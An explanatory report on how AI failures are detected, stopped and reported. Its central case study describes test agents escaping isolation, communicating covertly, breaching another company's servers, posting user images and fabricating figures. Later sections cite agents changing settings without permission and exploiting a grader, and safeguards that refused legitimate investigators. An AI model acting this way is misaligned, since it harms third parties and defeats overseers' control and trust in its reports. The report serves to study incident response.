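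Staff at the triage hospital would often be falsely reassured. Only 2% of the old readings belong to patients in real danger, so a nurse who noticed 20 of them would have a 67% chance of never seeing a dangerous one. Twenty harmless cases are only weak evidence of safety, because even if the true rate were 14%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing 20 in a row.

In their work for NIST, Rao and colleagues recorded pressures of speed, cost and workload. These pressures make it more tempting to carry on. A short-staffed team has less time to look into each alert or ask whether another team has seen something similar.

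Incentives matter too, because stopping a system costs money. If a pause costs *C* and would prevent aaloss of *L* when the warning is real, it is worthwhile on average when the chance that the warning is real is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, if a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and delayed work, and a failure would cost $10 million, the organisation should pause when that chance is above 0.2%. But if $9 million of the loss would fall on other companies, an organisation that counts only its own losses will wait until the chance is above 2%. A manager whose bosses care mainly about deadlines may wait longer still.

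### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed more than six weeks of warnings at OpenAI. Most of what outsiders know about these warnings comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can find and use security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on isolation to keep the agents from doing harm. The agents got past that isolation, and some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to their test questions. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

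| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team notices agents communicating and using the internet without permission | Leaders of the July security response do not learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity makes a shared internal service unavailable | Staff take the service offline on 5 July and rebuild it |
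| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | On 17 July, OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach | It informs Hugging Face and blocks the test |

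Responders investigated the June alert, correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, and identified the unplanned coordination between agents. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop, and OpenAI does not explain why.

One possible reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked like the test working as intended. Responders worried about an outside intruder may also be relieved to trace the activity to a colleague's experiment. If that happened here, they judged the activity safe because they knew where it came from.

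The response in July was more forceful. When the shared service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness they knew about and told the software's maker. Rebuilding the service also cut off the agents' communication as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, although other responders at OpenAI had identified the communication eight days earlier.

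By 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, the agents had regained access to the internet and were communicating again. OpenAI had repaired one service, but the agents were still looking for a way around the restrictions.

Over the following days, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. When Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer that might itself be a victim. OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone there yet suspected its own agents, even though people at the company had known since May that agents were reaching the internet.

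The alert on 19 July concerned accounts in OpenAI's own research systems and did not mention Hugging Face either. The two companies discovered the connection only when they compared evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

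### How long it took

OpenAI's timeline makes it possible to calculate several delays:

- 55 days from the team's observation in late May to the link with Hugging Face.
- 23 days from the June alert to the link.
- Nine days from the start of the compromise to the link.
- Four days from Hugging Face's disclosure to the link.
- About five and a half hours, from 12:03 to 17:37 UTC, between the alert on 19 July and the first stopped runs.

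Early news coverage made the delay seem shorter. Before OpenAI published the earlier signals, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the delay as at least a week.

The 14 days between the June alert and the start of the compromise may be the most important period, because that was when OpenAI had time to prevent it. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough, since other runs could have found the same weaknesses. But it would have given OpenAI a reason to look at the agents' behaviour before starting more tests.

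Most of the delay occurred because people judged a signal to be harmless or treated it as a smaller problem than it was. Technical work accounted for little of it. Responders took the damaged service offline on 5 July, the day of the alert, and needed only about a day after the 19 July alert to find the link.

The timing may also have slowed OpenAI's response. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, when many organisations have fewer staff working. The last came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Over the next five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI does not say whether it would have responded faster on a weekday.

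Even after the company understood what had happened, it did not know everything that was running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On 29 July they found and shut down another version from the same family, which was handling little traffic. Anyone who asked between those dates whether the models were off would probably have been told, incorrectly, that they were.

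### Hugging Face's side

Hugging Face had to respond without knowing who was attacking it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it uses language models to pick out real threats from the noise in its security data. No single signal revealed the attack, but the software found it by connecting several, which nobody at OpenAI had managed to do.

The intruders spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that serious ones page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests they did not always do so before. It also closed the flaws the agents had used, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

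Hugging Face's investigators then tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse the log of the attack, but the providers' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Hugging Face said the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reported the refusals.

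The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advises others to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack, though it does not argue against safeguards on commercial models. This advice is much easier to follow for a company that hosts AI models than for the triage hospital.

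These refusals did not delay OpenAI's discovery, which depended on its own warnings, but they could have slowed an organisation with no other model to use. The commercial safeguards kept investigators from studying the attack, while OpenAI had deliberately switched off similar safeguards for the agents that carried it out.

### What the wider review found

How an organisation classifies a problem affects who hears about it. OpenAI (2026) first announced the attack under the heading "Security". In September it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had initially understood the event primarily as a security issue. It had since concluded that the cause was misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not intend.

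A security team looks for a weakness in a system and closes it, as OpenAI did in early July. A team that studies misalignment would ask why the agents had tried to get out and whether they would try again. Whether they would try again mattered more on 7 July, because the rebuilt service still had flaws that nobody knew about.

OpenAI then began checking old training and test runs, working backwards month by month from the attack. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In two cases, models had uploaded data to public websites without asking the user. In another, a model made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.

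Later that month, OpenAI reported that agents had posted 53 user-supplied images to image-hosting sites. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) notes that the links were not publicly listed and that OpenAI had most of the images removed. According to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026), OpenAI would not say when the agents had posted the images. Two months after first disclosing the attack, the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done.

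By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The review covers roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

One of the newly discovered incidents took place on 18 June, before that month's alert, when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The site held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. A proper search for other cases on 27 June might have found this one nine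 days after it happened.

New kinds of behaviour also fit poorly into reporting categories set outside a company. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had filled a German wiki with their own material. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a European code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki case does not clearly count as either. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew of the case weeks before the company confirmed it. If so, the warning reached people with authority, but they did not make it public.

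### "Rogue" agents and organisational choices

OpenAI gives two main reasons for its failure to catch such incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient security controls and that models had improved faster than it expected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that weaknesses in how staff responded to early signs and passed them on also contributed. It concedes that some signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published on the same day uses the milder "could have".

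Singh argues that the common description of the attack as agents "going rogue" treats the agents' freedom to choose their actions as the cause, and so hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions in which they acted. OpenAI built the models, ran the test, decided which safeguards to switch off and allowed the run to continue.

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have been warning that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said that OpenAI's first announcement was primarily public relations and secondarily an admission of fault.

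OpenAI's own account describes several organisational choices. The company already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests involved in the attack. It also gave agents test questions that may have been impossible. The 898 questions included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the questions the agents discussed with each other. An agent that rarely gives up has more reason to try an unintended method when it cannot solve a problem by the intended one.

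The agents found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, and OpenAI had tested the isolation before relying on it, so a reasonable company might have failed to foresee the escape. That is a weaker excuse for the delay, because the security tool raised an alert in June, and people read it and decided to let the run continue.

Hindsight makes the decision to let the run continue look worse than it may have been. It would have been an understandable mistake if 500 earlier alerts of the same kind had come from harmless tests, but it would look careless if only three had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the on-call staff thought was happening, and the outside inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI had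 investigated itself.

The missing reasoning also makes it hard to say how far normalisation of deviance explains the case. Singh uses Vaughan's idea to warn that repairing a service can become enough to justify carrying on, which fits the restart on 7 July. But people can get used to a problem only if they know about it, and the leaders of the July response did not understand what the agents were doing. They seem to have lacked information. Normalisation better explains the June decision, if the staff had already seen a lot of odd behaviour in tests and come to expect it.

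### New rules for raising the alarm

OpenAI already had a policy for raising concerns, including about the safety of its technology. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, offered anonymous reporting and prohibited retaliation. AIWI's review noted that it promised an acknowledgment within two business days and an update within 30 days. Those limits may suit a dispute about company practice, but they are far too slow when an agent is attacking another company, because only 23 days passed between the June alert and the link with Hugging Face.

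The new rules are meant to work much faster. Monitors now examine models' reasoning and actions in many more training runs and tests, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building software to stop a test if nobody answers the page.

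In June the run continued because nobody had decided to stop it. Under the new rule, a serious run should stop unless somebody can show it is safe to continue. That is a large improvement, but how well the rule works depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. The June responders correctly explained the unusual activity, and a responder in a hurry might again accept "it's only a test" and close the alert.

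The rule could also frustrate people. Suppose the monitors produce 200 serious alerts a month, of which one is real, and responders can clear 90% within half an hour. Responders would have to pause about 20 runs a month, nearly all because of false alarms. Researchers waiting for results would soon see the pauses as a nuisance and press responders to clear alerts faster. To keep the rule working, OpenAI has to reduce false alarms or accept the lost time.

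OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors with hindsight, at least for its review of old runs, and they may do less well on new kinds of misbehaviour. An ordinary security tool had raised an alert two weeks before the breach, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

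Other changes deal with that problem more directly. OpenAI is defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Under a procedure announced in September, any employee can ask safety and alignment staff to review a suspected case of misbehaviour. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can take it to senior leaders if their colleagues disagree. The team that noticed the agents in May would now have a clear place to report what it saw.

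Singh wants a stricter rule for restarts. Before work resumes, a safety team would have to consider what both research and security staff had found. The team could demand changes beyond the repaired service or refuse the restart. The company would have to record its reasons for any decision to go ahead.

Such a review would take time, and it could become a formality if the safety team approved nearly every request. But it might have changed what happened on 7 July. A reviewer would have had to ask the research teams what they had seen, and the team from May could have reported that agents were communicating and reaching the internet. The June responders could have added that they had traced similar activity to ExploitGym. The security staff knew that agents had taken over a shared service. Together, those findings would have made it much harder to justify starting again just because the service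 had been rebuilt.

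## How a failing system is stopped and repaired

Once a warning reaches someone who can act on it, the harm continues until that person stops the system. A simple model gives the total:

harm = rate of damage × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

In the triage hospital, old blood pressure readings endanger two patients a month. Suppose the hospital takes three months to notice the flaw, two weeks to decide what to do and a day to switch off the automatic filling. In that time the flaw endangers seven patients, six of them before anyone notices. Noticing it in half the time would spare three patients, while deciding in half the time would spare less than one.

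The time taken to decide whether to stop a system can matter far more when the software does damage thousands of times a minute. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The software was conventional and much simpler than today's AI, but the difficulty of stopping it was much the same.

### Knight Capital

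Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that did this. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

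The fullest account of what followed is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC, that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. A technician had missed one of the eight servers, and nobody had checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

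When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept trading after each order was complete. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

Senior staff saw a large position building up at the market open, so they probably detected the problem early in the 45 minutes. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute discussion would have cost about $100 million. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders still arrived with the flag that activated Power Peg, so those servers began to run it too.

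Knight reasonably guessed that the new code was at fault, since new code often causes new problems. Removing it made things worse because the servers went back to an earlier version while orders still used the flag with its new meaning.

An automatic limit could have stopped the trading without anyone diagnosing the fault. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. Growing at their average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. Staff watched the positions on a tool that did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

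Knight had also received a smaller warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data following a weekend drill. It fixed that system, but the SEC found that it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Six ways to respond

Knight could have disconnected its software without knowing the cause. Most other responses need more information.

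| Response | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the system | Authority, a working off switch and another way to do the work | Stopping does more harm than the fault |
| Restrict a function, permission or group of users | Knowledge of which part is dangerous | The harm also comes from another part |
| Roll back to an earlier version | A saved version that still fits the data and software around it | The surroundings have changed, or the old version has the same fault |
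| Patch the software, instructions or filters | A known cause and time to test the repair | The patch hides a symptom or breaks something else |
| Retrain the model | Examples of the failure and a way to measure improvement | Retraining takes time and can change other behaviour |
| Recall the model | A list of who has copies, and power over them | Some copies are out of reach |

The triage hospital could pause the whole assistant, but this would do more harm than the flaw if sorting patients by hand slowed nurses enough to endanger five people a month. The hospital could instead restrict the form by switching off only the automatic filling. Nurses would then have to measure the blood pressure of about 100 more patients a month, which would take five hours at three minutes each. This is clearly better, but the hospital can choose it only if it has traced the fault to the form.

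Rolling back to the last good version is often the quickest repair, although OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 still took about a day. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google uses AI to keep its services running. It warns that AI-written code may bring dozens of changes in a short time, which makes a rollback riskier because it could also remove security fixes. It recommends switching off only the faulty feature, or having AI write a patch quickly.

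A patch may not last. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had AI agents make 3,000 attempts to repair 20 broken software systems. In 782 of the 1,948 failed attempts, the change was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next event that triggered the fault.

Retraining can remove a fault that filters don't reliably catch. But it may also change how the model behaves in unrelated uses, so the developer has to repeat its tests. Meanwhile, someone has to contain the fault in another way.

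A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall open weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. The developer can publish a corrected version and warn the users it knows about, but the old copies will keep working, and people who want the faulty behaviour have no reason to update. Open weights also have an advantage in an emergency, since no vendor can take away a model that a hospital runs on its own computers.

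None of these responses undoes what a system has already done. A rollback does not return a payment, restore a deleted file that has no backup or make a leaked secret private again. Damage can also persist inside the software. In 507 of the failed attempts that Fu and colleagues studied, harm from the original fault, such as duplicate records, remained at the end.

When an action can't be undone, a mistake has to be detected before the action takes effect. If a bank holds transfers for an hour, a monitor that takes 20 minutes to detect a mistaken transfer can still stop it, but if transfers are instant, the monitor can only report the loss.

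### The cost of stopping

Stopping a system also takes away the useful work it does. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying users would get GPT-4o back (Fortune, 2026). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post in which Altman called the sudden removal of models that people used in their work "a mistake". Altman also thought that some people were more attached to particular models than they had been to earlier technology.

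OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* reports that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by then. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

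OpenAI was replacing an old product rather than containing a failure. But that product, GPT-4o, had become too flattering that April, and users valued its warmth. If people like the behaviour that harms them, some of them may ask for the system back.

The US military's removal of Claude in 2026 is a better-documented case of dependence. It too began with a dispute, not a malfunction, when Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at once but gave the Pentagon six months because military platforms already relied on it.

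Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The software around the model can also take a long time to replace. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes the difficulties that staff and contractors reported in March:

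- One contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.
- Palantir, which makes the military's Maven intelligence and targeting platform, would have to rebuild parts of it.
- Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel.
- Others delayed the change, either because they were still using Claude or because they expected the dispute to end.

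The move went faster than the certification estimate suggested. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved, and that all of Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes Michael as saying that some users preferred the new models and that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The Pentagon finished the move more than a month after its deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

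In an emergency, the Pentagon could probably have cut off Claude much sooner, but it would have lost the work that depended on it. That loss affects the exposure model, because an organisation that would lose more by stopping a system will usually take longer to decide whether to stop it.

### Services that cannot stop

A failing system needs a safe state to return to, and some services don't have one. An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and a hospital has to treat heart attacks when they happen. Whether a state is safe can also depend on the surroundings. A stopped driverless taxi is safe in a parking bay but a hazard in the middle of a junction.

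In their review of critical infrastructure, Thapa and colleagues imagine a power company whose staff use a vendor's AI assistant. The assistant draws on manuals, maintenance records and the vendor's advice. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe change to the grid. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, which makes the failure harder to contain.

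The operator could intervene only if the company had prepared several things in advance:

- Information about the recommendation, including its source, how uncertain it is and any safety limit it would break.
- Clear authority to reject it or disconnect the assistant.
- A manual procedure, with enough trained staff to run it.
- A list of the other tools that use the assistant's output, so that staff can isolate them too.
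- An agreement with the vendor about who can withdraw or roll back the model.

Thapa and colleagues found that general commitments to human oversight may not specify how staff should escalate a decision, isolate a model or switch to a fallback while the service keeps running. Operators may also have little access to a vendor's model and few opportunities to test a repair. They can't shut the system down at every warning, because cutting off power over a false alarm also does harm.

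The review therefore recommends judging a safeguard by the total time from the start of unsafe behaviour to effective containment. A detector that responds in one second is little help if approval takes an hour.

### When a failure outruns the response

Knight's losses were limited partly because one company controlled all the faulty servers. A failure could become a catastrophe, with severe and lasting harm across much of society, if nobody could contain it in time. Speed, spread, shared causes and the loss of human fallback make this more likely.

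Speed makes each minute of delay more harmful. Spread can be worse, because past a certain point responders can't catch up. Suppose a fault reaches 10% more systems each hour, and responders can isolate 50 systems an hour. If they start when 400 systems are affected, the fault adds about 40 in the next hour and they remove 50, so the total gradually falls. If they start when 600 are affected, the fault adds about 60, and the total keeps growing. The threshold is 500 systems, which an unchecked fault reaches less than two and a half hours after it reaches 400.

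A single cause can disable both a service and the help needed to repair it. For example, engineers who use an AI model to investigate failures lose that tool when the model itself is faulty. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI systems meant to protect infrastructure could also react to one another and amplify a disturbance. Switching off the AI does not restore the service if staff no longer have the skill or numbers to do the work by hand.

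There is some evidence for each condition, but it is uneven. The Knight case shows how much damage a fast failure can do. A five-second automatic pause probably ended the fall in the Flash Crash, so some fast failures can also be stopped quickly. OpenAI's agents crossed into another company's systems, and in July OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to stop the first runs. Detection can take far longer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents, one of which went unnoticed for months.

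Evidence that different models make the same mistakes supports the concern that their failures have shared causes. There is weaker evidence that people become unable to take over when an AI system is stopped. A study of colonoscopy suggests that people may perform worse without AI after getting used to it, but Pentagon staff could still go back to Excel.

None of these cases combined all four conditions on a large scale, and people or automatic safeguards eventually stopped every failure. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of AI failures cascading through infrastructure is sparse. The argument that such failures could lead to catastrophe therefore combines problems that were observed separately, and nobody has good data on how likely they are to occur together. Past recoveries offer only limited reassurance, because most organisations could still do without AI at the time.

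### AI agents as first responders

If people are too slow to stop a failure, AI agents might do it faster. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, proposes that agents investigate every alert, fix what they can and call an engineer only for something new. Companies now set alarms to go off rarely because engineers have limited attention. An agent could look into thousands of small irregularities that would not justify waking a person. Tane has a commercial interest in the idea, since he is building a product to do this, but the point about attention is sound.

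Some companies already work partly this way. Anthropic uses Claude as the first responder when its system for testing and releasing code fails. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and most often helps by proposing a fix that an engineer reviews. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that at Google, AI-generated guesses about the causes of incidents cut the average time to contain them by 10%. These gains matter most when damage builds up slowly, since a 14-minute wait at Knight's average rate of loss would have cost over $140 million.

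Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, replies to Tane in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to resolve many incidents, but worries about a complex incident that they can't handle, where they try to fix it, make it worse and keep trying. People would then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

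Hochstein supports this forecast by pointing to accidents involving complex automation, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and to the unexpected methods that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face. Knight's technicians also made a failure worse by trying to repair it, so the danger is not limited to AI systems.

The tests by Fu and colleagues give more direct evidence. The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, repaired 64.3% of the systems. Across all models, agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, so they were rarely slow to find something useful to do. But 672 attempts failed even though the agent carried out every step of the correct repair. In about half of these, the agent stopped before the system had recovered. In nearly all the rest, it broke a safety rule, for example by correcting a limit and then raising it too high.

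In 448 of the failed attempts, agents also changed settings they had no permission to change. For the eight models with five reasoning levels, going from the lowest level to the highest raised the success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the cost more than doubled. In an earlier version of the tests, an agent found a flaw that let it run its own code on the system that graded it.

The researchers chose difficult tasks and did not test people on them, so the results don't show whether an engineer would have done better. They cite a study of database repairs in which human specialists safely fixed 93.4% of cases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

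Agents could still reduce the average cost of a failure. Suppose a failure costs $1,000 a minute and an engineer takes an hour to fix it, so each failure costs $60,000. Now suppose an agent fixes 64% of failures in ten minutes and, after the same ten minutes, passes the rest to the engineer, who still needs an hour. The average cost falls to 0.64 × $10,000 + 0.36 × $70,000 = $31,600. But if the agent caused an extra $30 million loss in one incident out of 1,000, that would add $30,000 to the average and cancel the saving. Tane's argument is mostly about ordinary failures, while Hochstein's is about a rare one that a test with 20 tasks is unlikely to reveal.

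Safeguards can make the rare disaster less likely. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is deciding whether a repair is safe, not thinking of one, so its method also lets the software gather evidence, call a person or do nothing instead of making a repair. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai and Yu (2026) simulate each repair first, then carry out low-risk ones automatically and send high-risk ones to a person. This reduced collateral damage from 25.6% to 5.2% and added only about eight seconds to the average recovery. But a simulation can miss what its builders have forgotten. For example, a simulation of Knight's servers would have helped only if it had included Power Peg.

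Google's main response agent acts alone on minor incidents but needs a person's approval for critical operations. If it can't find the cause of an incident, it passes its investigation history to an engineer. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions at once, which addresses Hochstein's fear that people will have to fight the agents for control.

Agents that work within these sensible limits are probably worth using for small, reversible repairs. Large or irreversible repairs should still need a person's approval unless waiting for it would clearly do more harm. That person must also be able to take over the repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think it is counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills that can't keep up with the growth of the work, and want engineers to design safeguards instead. But an engineer trained that way could press the Red Button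 during a complex failure and then have to repair by hand a system that only agents had repaired before.

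## How incidents are reported and investigated

Fixing the triage form protects only one hospital's patients. If the vendor has sold the same product to 40 other hospitals of the same size, old readings will endanger about 80 more people a month until those hospitals learn of the flaw. They will learn of it only if someone records the case in enough detail and passes it on.

### What a useful record holds

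The other hospitals would learn very little from a report of "an AI triage error". They need to know whether they run the same product, which conditions led to the harm and what to change.

| Record | In the triage case | What another hospital could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The form, the rating model and the bed system | Check whether it uses any of them |
| Conditions | A long queue, a temporary nurse and an optional field | Judge whether the same thing could happen there |
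| Sequence of events | A skipped measurement, an old reading, a rating of two, no second look | Find a step it could block |
| Harm, or how close it came | A collapse after three hours | Decide how urgently to act |
| Cause, and how certain it is | The rating rose when investigators entered the real reading | Avoid repairing the wrong part |
| Response | Staff switched off the automatic filling | Copy the repair |
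| Exposure | 2,000 patients a month, 5% of them with an old reading | Estimate how many of its own patients are at risk |

The reports that laws require can be much less detailed. According to the text on Counsel Stack, California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. That is enough for a first alert, when a company may know little else, but other companies could learn almost nothing from it.

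The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for more. Companies that have signed it must update their report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to a comparison of the laws by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Their reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures.

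### Why counts mislead

The number of incidents in a database depends on more than how often AI systems fail:

recorded incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone notices and records

Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 300 the next. Failures may have tripled. Or AI use may have doubled while the failure rate per use halved, leaving the total number of failures unchanged, and journalists may have covered three times the share of failures. Nobody has a count of total use across all AI systems, so the database alone can't show which explanation is right.

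Whether a failure gets recorded depends heavily on press coverage. A driverless taxi that blocks a junction makes the news because anyone can film it, while a wrong triage rating usually stays in a hospital's files. The count also depends on how each database defines an incident. If a lender's model misjudges 10,000 applicants, one database might count one incident and another 10,000. A third might count none until a court or regulator finds that the lender broke the law.

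Some harms are so diffuse that no victim can notice them. Suppose a fault in a recruitment tool cuts one group's chance of an interview from 20% to 18%. Among 10,000 applicants from that group, 200 lose an interview because of the fault. They make up only about one in 41 of the group's 8,200 rejected applicants, and none of them can tell from their own rejection letter that the fault affected them. Detecting it requires comparing the whole group's interview rate with that of other applicants, and the employer may be the only one with the data.

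### Two public databases

Anyone can submit a published report of an alleged harm or near-harm involving AI to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it qualifies. They then group reports of the same event under one incident number. The database contains well over 1,000 incidents.

The OECD's AI incidents monitor uses software to scan news articles, group those about the same event and classify them. The monitor separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have. The software covers far more articles than volunteers could read, but it can misread a story or split one event into several. Human editors make fewer of these mistakes, but they depend on what people choose to submit and have less time for each case as submissions grow.

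Readers would learn little about AI safety from comparing the two totals, because the databases count different things in different ways. Both work mainly from published accounts, so their largest gap is incidents that nobody has written about publicly. The bleeding man's case would probably appear in neither unless his family spoke to a reporter.

Companies' own records can reveal incidents they never announced, which a database built from news stories would miss. In May 2026, METR published a risk report based partly on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. This figure can't be used to calculate a failure rate because it comes without a count of the tasks the agents performed.

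### Reporting duties in December 2026

A legal duty to report incidents could fill some of these gaps. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with laws that include incident reporting. The EU has one rule for high-risk AI systems and a separate code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What counts | Status |
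|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | Rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
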